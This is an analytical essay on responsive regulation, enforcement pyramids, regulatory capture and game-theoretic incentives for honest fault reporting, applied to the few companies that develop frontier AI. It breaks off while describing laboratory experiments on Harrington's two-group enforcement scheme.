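# Responsive regulation and enforcement pyramids for a small number of AI developers

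## The enforcement pyramid and the problem of regulating a few firms

Responsive regulation is the theory that a government agency should decide how to enforce rules against a company based on how that company has behaved. Officials should begin with persuasion, turn to harsher measures if persuasion fails, and ease off when the company complies. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) and drew it as an enforcement pyramid, with mild, common responses at the base and severe, rare ones at the tip. Many of their examples came from coal mines, nursing homes and drug factories. Governments are now writing rules for a very different industry, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One agency may deal with the same few firms for years, and it is an open question whether the theory works under those conditions.

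### What inspectors cannot see

Inspectors see very little of what goes on inside a business. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate that American nuclear regulators monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. The government health department sent one inspector to the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. The company's head office sent three people unannounced twice a year, for more than a week each time. An agency in this position learns of most faults only if someone inside the firm tells it.

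What people in a firm will tell an agency depends on how it uses the information. *Prosecution for OHS Offences* (Gunningham 2007), a study of occupational health and safety law in Australian mining, describes an industry that experienced both lax and severe enforcement. In New South Wales, 33 people died in coal mines over seven years without a prosecution. Then four miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into old, flooded workings and drowned. The state prosecuted, and the courts convicted the two operating companies and two mine managers. Mining companies responded by putting much energy into training staff not to incriminate themselves or disclose the circumstances of an alleged breach. The mine owners were fighting the prosecutions at the time and had reason to exaggerate the harm the prosecutions did. Still, an agency has to punish some faults or firms will learn to ignore the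 rules, and if it punishes every fault they will learn to hide them.

### Deterrence and compliance

Two schools had long disagreed about how to escape this. The deterrence school assumes that a company obeys only when the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by cheating, so agencies should catch offenders and punish them. The compliance school aims to get the fault repaired, so officials advise, negotiate and warn, and prosecute only as a last resort or not at all. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, most regulators favored compliance and most scholars of regulation favored deterrence. The scholars took the regulators' mildness as a sign that industry had captured them, while the regulators thought the scholars didn't understand how to get results.

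Braithwaite drew his solution from coal-mine safety, the subject of his 1985 book *To Punish or Persuade*, which examined 39 mine disasters. His *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* later summarized the argument in six postulates. The central one is that executives care about profit but also about obeying the law and behaving responsibly, and that which of these prevails varies with the moment. An agency that only persuades will therefore fail against firms acting on profit, while an agency that mostly punishes will insult people who were trying to do the right thing and erode their good will. Punishment is also expensive, since a highly punitive inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines", and it leads firms to look for loopholes and the state to write ever more detailed rules to close them. The last postulate, which matters most for AI, is that an agency has to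 rely on persuasion when technology changes faster than anyone can revise the rules.

Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War, concluded that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey as long as they believed the evaders faced a real threat of punishment. These percentages are one administrator's impressions and shouldn't be applied to other industries. But they explain why punishing a few firms might affect firms that are never punished. The political scientist John Scholz, using game theory and assuming that firms care only about money, reached nearly the same conclusion as Braithwaite, that regulators should cooperate first, retaliate against cheating, and then forgive.

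### The pyramid of sanctions

The pyramid turns that advice into a sequence of steps. At the base, an inspector points out a fault and persuades the firm to fix it, and most enforcement stops there. If persuasion fails, the agency sends a warning letter. If the firm ignores the letter, the agency imposes a civil penalty, a fine that needs no criminal case. Criminal prosecution comes next. Above that, the agency suspends the firm's licence or temporarily closes a plant, and at the tip it permanently revokes the licence, which ends the business. In the drawing, the area of each layer shows the share of enforcement activity at that level.

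Ayres and Braithwaite cared more about the pyramid's shape than about the particular measures in it. They thought this set of measures might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes but would not suit banking. Where companies hold no licence, the most severe sanction can be keeping a product off the market, as it is for drug regulators. Officials also ease sanctions when a firm reforms and are willing to treat it as a good citizen again. Without that prospect, a firm would have little reason to stop resisting once a dispute had begun.

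An enforcement pyramid needs many steps because an agency can almost never use a drastic penalty. If its only real power is to take a television station off the air, politicians and the public will accept that step only for an extraordinary offence. Every broadcaster knows this, so the implied threat behind an ordinary request carries no weight. The middle steps also discourage stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite take up a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a rational firm puts off compliance even when compliance is cheap, because delay postpones the cost and bargaining may win concessions. If each refusal brings a heavier penalty and more frequent inspections, the firm no longer gains by delaying.

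In *The regulatory state and beyond*, the legal scholar Colin Scott calls an enforcement ladder without middle steps a "broken pyramid". He contrasts it with Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, which lets officials use compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payment notices before they prosecute. Scott also describes British inspectors of prisons and other public bodies who had no formal sanctions and relied on naming offenders in the press. This sometimes worked, but Scott treats it as a stopgap rather than a model to follow.

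### Why the top sanction is supposed to help persuasion

Ayres and Braithwaite argue, counter-intuitively, that the more severe an agency's top sanction (the harshest response it can use), the less often officials will need to punish anyone. A firm deciding whether to grant a polite request considers where refusal could lead. If refusal would credibly lead to harsher and harsher sanctions, the last of which would close the business, the firm does best to comply at the base of the pyramid. Officials can stay friendly because both sides know they can escalate. The theory therefore predicts that with a taller pyramid, more cases will be resolved at the bottom and fewer at the top.

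The idea grew out of a survey of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which found a group with enormous powers and almost no record of using them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, for example, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences. A lawyer for a consumer group described the Tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Ayres and Braithwaite called such agencies "benign big guns", and the phrase is now also used for the top sanction itself. They acknowledged that the survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. It found that severe powers and gentle persuasion go together, but did not show that the powers make the persuasion effective.

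Another reason for a severe top sanction is that some proprietors will not respond to any penalty. Nursing home regulators told Braithwaite of owners who resented the government so much that they let it put them out of business. Fines are useless against such people, so the agency has to be able to stop them from operating.

### The pyramid of strategies

Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for whole industries, with a different way of regulating at each layer. The base is self-regulation, where the state agrees on a goal with the industry and lets firms decide how to reach it. The next layer is enforced self-regulation. The top two layers are command regulation, where the state writes the rules. Officials may choose whether to punish a breach in the lower of these layers, but must punish it in the higher. An industry that abuses the freedom at the base can expect legislators to impose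 stricter regulation, so trade associations have a reason to discipline their own members.

The AI debate keeps returning to arrangements that resemble enforced self-regulation. Under this model, each firm writes rules for its own operations. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and public interest groups are invited to comment. The firm then pays for an internal compliance group to enforce the rules, while government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough. The approved rules are legally binding, so the state can punish a firm for breaking its own rules. In Braithwaite's design, the head of the compliance group must also report to the agency every time management overrules the group, or face criminal liability.

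The advantage of letting companies write their own rules is that they understand the plant and can revise the rules in months, when a general law would take years. But Ayres and Braithwaite grant that companies may be more capable than the government of regulating their own activities without being more willing to do so. The approach therefore depends on whether the agency knows enough to recognise weak rules.

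Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)*, a blog essay, attributes the book's large audience partly to timing, because it had something for both sides of a debate between supporters of drastic deregulation and supporters of stricter enforcement. British governments wrote related principles into an Enforcement Concordat in 1998 and a statute in 2008. Mascini's *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) notes that agencies had trouble carrying out gradual escalation, and suggests that officials liked the pyramid because it justified in theory the professional autonomy they already wanted. Scott reports a separate complaint from lawyers, that responsive enforcement treats identical breaches differently according to the offender's attitude. That complaint will come up early in an industry of five rivals who watch each other closely.

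### Who the frontier developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing power used by five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at OpenAI to about 615,000 at SpaceXAI. All five are American or belong to American parent companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) puts the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 of six leading AI firms in China. So the world total is around a dozen, and a regulator in any one country may have real leverage over fewer.

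Laws have to draw the line more exactly, and they mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators first set that figure at $100 million and raised it in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. The department must review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after.

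The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations, to identify models that pose "systemic risks". A list Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 contained 33 models above this threshold, from twelve developers, including Mistral, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two, from xAI and Anthropic, were estimated to be above 10^26, though several others had no numerical estimate.

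Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Nobody has settled whether to count compute spent on generating synthetic training data or on failed runs, and firms have an incentive to choose the answer that keeps them under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather define the regulated group by company, for example by annual spending on AI research or on compute. This also suits responsive regulation better, because an agency escalates in response to a firm's record, which outlasts any one of its models.

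### What changes when the firms are few

A regulator overseeing a dozen firms or fewer deals with each of them repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails in a one-off encounter, such as a customs offence by a foreigner passing through, because a profit-seeking offender who won't face the regulator again will cheat every time. A frontier developer, by contrast, always has another model coming and will have to deal with the same agency again.

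The agency can also give each firm its own team of officials. An inspectorate with thousands of workplaces can visit each one only occasionally, but a team that stays with one company learns its systems and gets to know its people, and people talk to officials they know. Braithwaite watched mine safety directors take inspectors aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask them to insist on it. But familiarity can also make officials more lenient. Scott cites findings that strictness depends partly on how much history officials share with the firm, which is why some governments rotate inspectors or appoint outsiders.

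The size of each firm also makes the television-station problem worse. Closing one nursing home leaves many others open, but barring one of five AI developers would remove a large part of the industry, and OpenAI alone serves around a billion users. The top sanction may therefore be one that no government would dare to use, and each firm can work that out.

Finally, the companies have more expertise than the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite found that drug companies' own inspectors, many of whom had doctorates, were often better trained than the government's and knew the product lines far better. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar shortage of technical skill in government for AI. An agency in that position depends on the firms both for information and for help understanding it.

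These conditions support two contrasting predictions. The first is that developers will benefit from honest reporting, because a developer that discloses a fault gets patience and help with the repair, while one caught hiding a fault loses the trust of officials it will face for years. The second is capture, meaning that the regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms at the public's expense. Officials who rely on a company's goodwill for all their information have a reason not to risk losing it by imposing a penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that policies which let cooperation grow also let capture and corruption grow, and they proposed bringing in third parties, such as public interest groups, to guard against this. In Western Australia, official inquiries raised the same concern about the mine safety regulator, and the state moved the job to another department. Both predictions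 can come true at once if firms report honestly to an agency that does nothing with the reports.

That makes the evidence hard to interpret. An agency that never uses its top sanction may have made persuasion work, or it may have given up, and its enforcement record looks the same either way. In New South Wales, the two could be told apart by the number of deaths, which did not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Experiments can vary one condition at a time, such as how long an inspector stays with a firm, but only in artificial settings. Statistical studies cover large numbers of real companies, so they usually examine industries with many firms. Case histories from nuclear power, aviation and banking come closest to the AI industry in structure. Accidents and scandals in those industries have exposed what firms left out of their reports, but they also influence which cases people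 choose to study. The AI enforcement record is the most direct evidence, but in December 2026 it is still very short.

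## What theory predicts: honest reporting and capture from the same conditions

People who expect to deal with each other for years will often give something up today to stay on good terms. For this reason, a developer may report a fault even when hiding it would save money, and an official may waive a penalty that the public needed, which brings the official close to capture. Game theory gives a rough measure of how much each must care about the future to make that sacrifice, and it suggests some ways to get honest reports without capture.

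### Scholz's enforcement game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, treated regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both are selfish than if both cooperate. The firm either complies or evades. The agency either enforces flexibly, overlooking trivial breaches and accepting cheaper ways to reach the goal, or enforces every rule to the letter. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do.

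Scholz based the payoffs loosely on two California air pollution cases. In one district, a company and the agency agreed on changes to production that cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, for considerably less money. In another, a company fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it as inefficiently as it could. Scholz made up the other two outcomes, in which one side exploits the other's good faith.

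| | Agency enforces flexibly | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2 million a year; emissions fall by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; emissions fall by 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million; emissions fall by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; emissions fall by 75 tons |

Suppose the two sides meet only once. Evading saves the firm $1 million whether the agency is flexible or strict, so the firm evades. Strict enforcement gets the agency an extra 25 tons of cuts whatever the firm does, so the agency is strict. They end up in the bottom right corner, where the firm pays $3 million for a cut of 75 tons. If the firm had complied and the agency had been flexible, the firm would have paid $2 million for a cut of 100 tons.

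If the agency and the firm meet every year, the agency can play tit-for-tat, which means being flexible in the first year and after any year in which the firm complies, and strict after any year in which it evades. A firm that evades once and then goes back to complying saves $1 million this year but pays an extra $2 million next year, because the agency will be strict with it while it complies. A firm that evades forever saves $1 million this year and loses $1 million in every later year. With these payoffs, neither plan is worthwhile if the firm's discount factor (a number between 0 and 1 for how much it values next year compared with this year) is above 0.5.

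Scholz calculated the discount factor by multiplying the ordinary time value of money by the firm's estimate of the chance that there will be another round. An average industrial corporation at the time had a cost of capital of up to 20 percent, which Scholz converted to a factor of about 0.8. Most firms would therefore cooperate even without any sense of civic duty.

Scholz's result holds under three conditions. The agency has to retaliate and forgive quickly, the firm has to care enough about future encounters, and the penalties and savings available in the industry have to make cooperation worth more to the firm than a legal fight. Small changes in those penalties and savings can matter a lot. In another of Scholz's invented examples, a firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to cooperate. If the agency lets cooperative firms use methods that are 10 percent cheaper, the threshold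 drops to 0.23. But if the agency improves its monitoring of cooperative firms but not evasive ones, and this raises the cost of cooperating by less than 2 percent, the threshold jumps to 0.92 and many firms would rather fight. An AI regulator could easily make this mistake by responding to each honest report with new testing duties that quieter rivals don't face.

### When it pays to report a fault

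In Scholz's basic game, the agency knows at the end of each round whether the firm complied. An AI regulator usually won't know, so the game must also include the chance that a violating firm gets caught.

Suppose a developer discovers a fault in one of its models. Concealing the fault saves the developer an amount *g*, which covers the repair, the delay and the bad publicity. The agency finds out with probability *p*, and if it does, it treats the developer strictly from the next period on, which costs the developer *L* in every period. If the discount factor is *d*, a loss of *L* in each later period is worth *L*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) today, and this sum equals *dL*/(1 − *d*). The developer only suffers the loss if the agency catches it, so honesty pays when

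*g* ≤ *pdL*/(1 − *d*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that concealing a fault saves a developer 10, the chance of detection is 0.2, and strict treatment costs 15 a period. The developer then does better by reporting the fault if its discount factor is at least about 0.77. The expected loss from concealment is 27 for a developer with a factor of 0.9, which reports the fault, but only 3 for one with a factor of 0.5, which hides it.

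The strict treatment also has to last at least five periods to deter the patient developer, whose discount factor is 0.9. Four periods amount to an expected loss of 9.3, less than the 10 it saves by concealment, while five amount to 11.1. This fits badly with the advice to forgive quickly. Tit-for-tat forgives after one round of good behavior, but one round of strict treatment here amounts to an expected loss of only 2.7. Quick forgiveness works when the agency detects every evasion, but when it detects only one in five, the punishment for that one has to make up for the four it missed.

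An agency could respond with the "trigger strategy" Scholz discusses, permanently refusing to cooperate with any firm whose record of minor evasions passes some limit. This deters a lot of cheating, but a blacklisted firm has no reason to reform. Refusing cooperation for a fixed term of several periods seems like the best compromise, with the length depending on how likely the agency was to miss the fault.

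The honesty condition leaves out the fine a developer may face for a violation it reports. Such a fine adds to the other disadvantages of reporting and gives the developer more reason to keep quiet. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, concluded that the fine should equal the expected penalty for concealment or fall just below it. If the fine for a concealed offence is 100 and the agency detects one in five, the fine for a self-report should be 20 or slightly less. An offender expects to lose about 20 either way, so the offence is no more tempting than before, and the offender might as well report it. The agency saves the money it would have spent investigating offenders who report themselves. Offenders who dislike risk also gain because they pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

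This result doesn't depend on repeated dealings, so it would hold even for a firm the agency never expects to deal with again. It is also an argument against complete amnesty. If the fine for a self-report were 5, offenders would still report, but more people would offend because the offence would cost them only 5. Repeated dealings give the agency some extra room to fine developers that report. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, concealment costs the developer 27 and saves it 10, so the agency could fine an honest developer up to 17 and still expect the report.

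Kaplow and Shavell assume, though, that offenders know what they have done. This seems to be an important gap for AI, because a developer may not know that its model has a dangerous capability until it runs the right test. If the law penalizes only the faults that a developer knew about and failed to report, the developer can avoid the penalty by testing less. So an agency that wants honest reports would also have to require the tests.

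### The same patience supports capture

Suppose an official who overlooks a fault loses 3 today, through lost credit for bringing a case and some risk of embarrassment, but gains 1 in every later period. The gain could be prompt answers to questions or an easier working life rather than a bribe. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains are worth 9 today, so the official overlooks the fault. An official with a factor below 0.75 would not. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a long relationship is a problem as well as an advantage, since a higher discount factor makes the developer more honest and the official easier to win over.

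In the survey of 96 Australian agencies that Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few companies, when those companies all belonged to one industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many of the inspectors had worked in the industry. An agency for frontier AI would probably fit all of these descriptions. This pattern is what we would expect if repeated dealings produce cooperation, but also if they produce capture, so the survey doesn't favor either explanation. Ayres and Braithwaite also note that corruption tends to be much more common in police squads that deal with the same lawbreakers for years, as in gambling and prostitution, than in squads that investigate burglaries and murders. Long contact lets each side find out slowly and safely whether the other can be trusted to keep a corrupt bargain.

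The traditional remedy is to rotate staff. Suppose the agency has a 0.2 chance of moving the official to other work in each period. The official's effective discount factor is now 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the later benefits are worth about 2.6 today. That is less than the 3 the official loses by overlooking the fault, so the deal fails. With these numbers, any chance of rotation above one in six would be enough. Rotation doesn't change the developer's position, because the agency keeps its files and the new official can read them.

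Ayres and Braithwaite are less keen on rotation, which they list among the remedies that get in the way of cooperation. Their concern is reasonable, since some of what an official knows about a company never gets into the files, and a newcomer will be worse at spotting that something is wrong. That lowers the chance of detection in the honesty condition. But the patient developer in the example would go on reporting until that chance fell from 0.2 to about 0.07, so the agency could lose quite a lot of knowledge before the developer stopped reporting honestly. How much knowledge an agency loses through rotation is an empirical question, and economists have tested rotation in laboratory experiments.

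Rotating officials does not stop a company from rewarding them with a job, because the company pays them after they have left the agency. The company also has a reason to keep its unspoken promise, since officials still in office can see whether it hired their former colleague. Preventing this takes separate rules on where officials may work after they leave, and those rules make hiring harder for an agency that has to recruit from a small pool of experts.

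Others would rather take away officials' discretion. According to Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader regarded the American Food and Drug Administration as a puppet of industry and argued that legal discretion benefits industry, not the consumer. Removing discretion would make it harder for officials to do favors, but it would also leave developers with nothing to gain from honesty unless the rules themselves grant a discount for self-reports. This is because the loss *L* in the honesty condition is the difference between how the agency treats a firm it trusts and how it treats one it doesn't. If officials have to treat every firm the same way, *L* is zero.

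### Why a few firms find it easy to organise

Companies can also work together to influence the whole agency rather than one official, and this is easier when there are few of them. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more readily than large ones because each member gets a bigger share of what the group wins. Suppose a weaker rule is worth 100 to an industry and the campaign for it costs 10. One of five equal firms would gain 20, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself if it had to. One of 500 equal firms would gain only 0.2, so it would leave the work to others. The public is far larger, so most people have little reason even to find out what the rule says.

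George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) applied this kind of reasoning to government agencies. Industries want things that only the state can provide, such as subsidies and barriers against new competitors, and they can offer politicians money and votes in return. Stigler concluded that regulation generally serves the industry it is supposed to control.

Scholz's game shows how this sort of pressure affects enforcement. In the game, strict enforcement gets the agency 25 more tons of pollution control than flexible enforcement does. If companies reward flexibility with political support that the agency values at 26 tons or more, the agency will be flexible with every firm, including those that evade, so all of them will evade. Firms could also act together and offer to comply with a lower standard, which the agency would accept if this was better than fighting all of them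 at once. Scholz thought this was most likely where an agency regulates a single, well-organised industry.

However, an industry has less reason to resist rules that benefit it as a whole. Frontier developers might benefit from such rules if an accident at one company would turn the public against all of them. They are also rivals, so a developer that has spent money on compliance would like its competitors to spend the same amount, and it employs people who can tell when a competitor's safety claims look wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) suggests using such rivalry deliberately by regulating only the dominant firm in an industry, because its unregulated competitors are well placed to notice any favors it gets. Five developers could therefore easily lobby together for a weak law and then report each other for breaking it. This makes Olson's theory a better reason to worry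 about how the rules get written than about how an agency enforces them.

### Capture without a bargain

Officials can come to serve an industry without getting anything in return. Kwak (2013), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, called this cultural capture. As ProMarket summarizes the argument, the American financial industry won over federal agencies before the 2008 crisis partly by persuading them that deregulation was good for the public. Kwak's explanation is that officials tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they consider higher in status, and people they know socially.

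All of these could be strong in AI. An agency that needs to understand frontier models has to hire people with technical training, and many of them will have studied or worked with the developers' staff. The developers also pay more and have access to the most advanced systems, so an official may reasonably assume that their researchers know best. Rotating officials between developers doesn't help much if the staff at those companies share the same outlook.

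Kwak's theory of cultural capture is hard to test. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak "completely" conceded that regulatory decisions always have too many possible causes, and that there is little data on things like whose children go to school together. Kwak's *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) adds that cultural capture was hard to distinguish from ordinary ideology. An official who decides not to delay a new model may have absorbed the developer's view, or may have looked at the evidence and concluded that the model is safe, and the decision looks the same from outside. The theory is still useful for deciding what to guard against, but one lenient decision is very weak evidence for it.

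Ayres and Braithwaite offer an even simpler explanation for some leniency, which is that officials want to avoid conflict. Most people will accept a slightly worse result to avoid an unpleasant argument, and regulators face more of these arguments than most. Executives avoid confrontation too, sometimes by agreeing to demands they consider unreasonable.

### Tripartism and the case for some capture

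Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in public interest groups, an arrangement they call tripartism. A public interest group gets all the information the agency has and takes part in negotiations between the agency and the firm. It can also sue or prosecute the firm under the same law as the agency. They argue for tripartism with a version of Scholz's game in which capture means the agency starts to care about the firm's payoff as well as its own.

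Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agency's own payoffs are 5 for being strict with a firm that complies, 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for a legal fight and 0 for being flexible with a firm that evades. The firm's payoffs mirror these, with 5 for evading a flexible agency and 0 for complying with a strict one. An agency that gives no weight to the firm's payoff will be strict even with a firm that complies, because 5 is more than 4. If the agency gives the firm's payoff 40 percent of the weight, being strict with a complying firm is worth only 3, less than the 4 from cooperation, so the agency is flexible instead. It still punishes evaders, because being flexible with them is worth 2 and a fight is worth 3. But if the weight on the firm's payoff rises to 70 percent, being flexible with an evader is worth 3.5, and the agency stops punishing evasion.

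This is why Ayres and Braithwaite claim that some capture is desirable. An agency that gives a little weight to firms' compliance costs will leave honest firms alone, and those firms can then cooperate safely. They call this "efficient capture", though it isn't capture in the usual sense and most people would call it being reasonable. An agency can fail by being too hostile as well as by being too friendly. But they admit that the order of the two thresholds depends on the payoffs. As an agency becomes more sympathetic, it may start to tolerate evasion before it stops harassing honest firms, in which case a little sympathy only does harm. A firm will also prefer to win enough sympathy to evade safely, if it can.

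Public interest groups are supposed to prevent this. If the agency lets an evader off, any of the groups can take the firm to court, so the firm has to win over every group as well as the agency. With four groups, it has to win over five organizations for the same benefit, which makes capture five times as expensive if each costs the same to win over. Some activists may refuse any amount of money, and then whatever the firm spent on the others is wasted.

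A group with the power to sue can also harass a firm that is complying. Ayres and Braithwaite expect this to happen mostly when groups lack information. A group that can't tell whether a firm is complying does best to attack every time, but one that sees the agency's files can attack only when a firm is evading the rules. Their example is the Australian trade union federation, which was powerful enough to be included and usually preferred cooperation. Even with this example, their case for tripartism remains, as they describe it, purely theoretical.

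Companies can also win over the public interest groups that serve as the third party, in much the same way as they win over agencies. Adding another guardian to watch the groups only creates the same problem with that guardian. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the role contestable, so that rival groups compete for the seat and each group's members can vote out leaders who have become too friendly with the industry. Even a group that stays away may have some influence if it could turn up later. Australia's federation of consumer organizations had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It relied on the standards body to warn it about the others, and the standards body had reason to do so because the federation would probably find out anyway and cause trouble.

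*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critical review of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that they don't take seriously enough the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. The criticism seems especially strong for frontier AI. Competition for the seat only works if several groups can do the job, and few organizations outside the developers can evaluate a frontier model. A group that depends on developers for money, staff or access to models will face the same pressures as the agency. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that tripartism won't work where the weaker party has neither power nor information, and they want the state to pay for that party's experts. Developers would also raise the self-serving but valid objection that every additional group with access to unreleased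 models and security plans is another possible source of leaks.

### A race between developers

The honesty condition can fail for AI developers in several ways, most obviously because they are racing each other. A developer may believe that the next model or two will decide which company wins, and so see, in Scholz's terms, a smaller chance that another round will matter. If the developer in the earlier example has a discount factor of 0.9 and comes to believe that its relationship with the agency has a 20 percent chance of ceasing to matter in each period, its effective discount factor falls to 0.72. That is below the threshold of 0.77, so it now hides the fault.

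A developer in a race also loses more by stopping to repair a fault. If concealment saves it 20 and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to about 0.87. But strict treatment also does more harm in a race, because it usually involves delay. If the gain from concealment and the harm from strict treatment both double, the threshold stays the same. Whether competition makes developers less honest therefore depends on whether they still expect to be competing when the punishment arrives.

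Developers that are falling behind may be the most likely to cheat. Scholz notes that a firm near bankruptcy cares little about future rewards, and cites research with Syng Rhee which found that firms falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law. An agency that supervises only a few developers could therefore watch those that are behind most closely, although the leader's faults might do more damage. A developer also has little reason to build a good record with an agency it thinks the next government will abolish, so cooperation can collapse well before the law changes.

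An agency can counter this by detecting evasion sooner. Scholz models uncertainty as a longer round, because the firm keeps gaining from evasion until the agency detects it. If detection takes two years instead of one, the discount factor per round falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Officials in weekly contact with a developer could shorten that delay considerably.

### Faults that are hard to detect

Even a very patient developer will hide faults if it is unlikely to get caught. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, honesty requires a detection probability of at least 0.074. If the agency found only one concealed fault in fifty, strict treatment would have to cost the developer about 56 a period, nearly four times as much as before.

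Some kinds of fault will be much more likely to be detected than others. Once a developer has released a model, millions of people use it and outside researchers can test it, so a fault in its ordinary behavior may come out whether or not the developer reports it. Developers can much more easily hide the results of internal tests and anything that happens with an unreleased model. To learn about these faults, the agency would mostly have to rely on employees to come forward. The theory therefore predicts that developers will be least honest about them, even though they are the faults a regulator would most like to hear about early.

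Mistaken accusations make this worse. It will often be unclear whether a developer hid a fault or missed it. Suppose the agency catches 20 percent of the developers that conceal a fault but also wrongly punishes 15 percent of those that were honest. Concealment then adds only about 5 percentage points to the chance of punishment. In the example, that added risk amounts to an expected loss of less than 7, while concealment saves 10. Ayres and Braithwaite make the same point about poorly informed public interest groups, whose errors in both directions give firms more reason to evade. An agency that can't tell an honest mistake from a lie therefore has to get better at telling them apart, not just increase the penalties. It could, for example, require developers to keep records of what they tested and when.

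### A top sanction that is too costly to use

The cost of strict treatment in the honesty condition is the cost that the developer expects, so it depends on how likely the government is to follow through. Suppose that losing its licence would cost a developer 200 a period, but there is only a 1 in 50 chance that the government would withdraw it. The expected cost is 4 a period. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, this gives an expected loss of 7.2 from concealment, which isn't enough to make the developer report. A milder restriction that costs 15 a period, but which the agency is certain to impose, gives an expected loss of 27 and so a much stronger incentive to report.

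Removing one of three suppliers would force its customers, possibly including government departments, to switch to the other two. Those suppliers might not have enough computing power to serve them and could raise prices. This problem does not arise in Kaplow and Shavell's model because they assume that the sanction is a fine that costs society nothing to impose.

Ayres and Braithwaite think that an agency can achieve a lot through its reputation. They cite a study by Keith Hawkins of British water pollution inspectors, who could threaten companies only with tiny fines. The inspectors talked instead about the shame of appearing in court, and tried to give the impression that companies would have to comply in the end. This might not work on a company with a large legal department and billions of dollars at stake. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise the danger that an agency that has never used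 its greatest power may lose in court, or have to back down politically, the first time it tries. An agency can also damage its reputation by what it says. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal complained about a gap in its legal powers by calling the Tribunal "a toothless tiger", and the phrase immediately appeared in headlines.

A better solution is to find severe sanctions that take few resources to use. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an idea from the economics of cartels, in which a short, harsh punishment is followed by better treatment if the offender cooperates with it. The American securities regulator persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who then published reports on the companies' misconduct. The threat was easy to believe because the companies carried out much of the punishment themselves. An AI agency could similarly make a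 developer pay for outside investigators and give them access to its systems until the investigators were satisfied.

The agency could also block the release of a developer's next model and leave the current one in service. Customers would lose only the improvement, which they could buy from a rival. A delay of several months in the middle of a race might cost the developer a lot of money. This is probably the closest thing to a usable top sanction in an industry with three suppliers, but it has no effect on a model that the developer wants only for internal research.

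## Experiments on leverage, staff rotation and auditors' pay

The calculations behind responsive regulation assume that people consider how cheating now will affect them several rounds later. Economists have tested this by paying students to act as firms and officials in a laboratory and by changing the rules for several hundred factories in India.

### Harrington's two groups

The theoretical paper *Regulatory dealing* describes a puzzle for economists in American pollution control. Firms complied much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected fine was small compared with the cost of complying. In 1988 Winston Harrington showed that complying could be rational if the agency treated firms according to their compliance records.

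In Harrington's scheme, the agency sorts firms into two groups. Firms in the lenient group face rare inspections and light fines, while those in the strict group face more frequent inspections and larger fines. A firm caught breaking the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one, where it has a chance of moving back if it passes an inspection.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, turned the scheme into a game. Firms face a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 in the lenient group, and a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300 in the strict group. If complying costs 200 a round, a firm that considered only the current round would cheat in both groups, because the expected fine is only 10 in the lenient group and 150 in the strict group.

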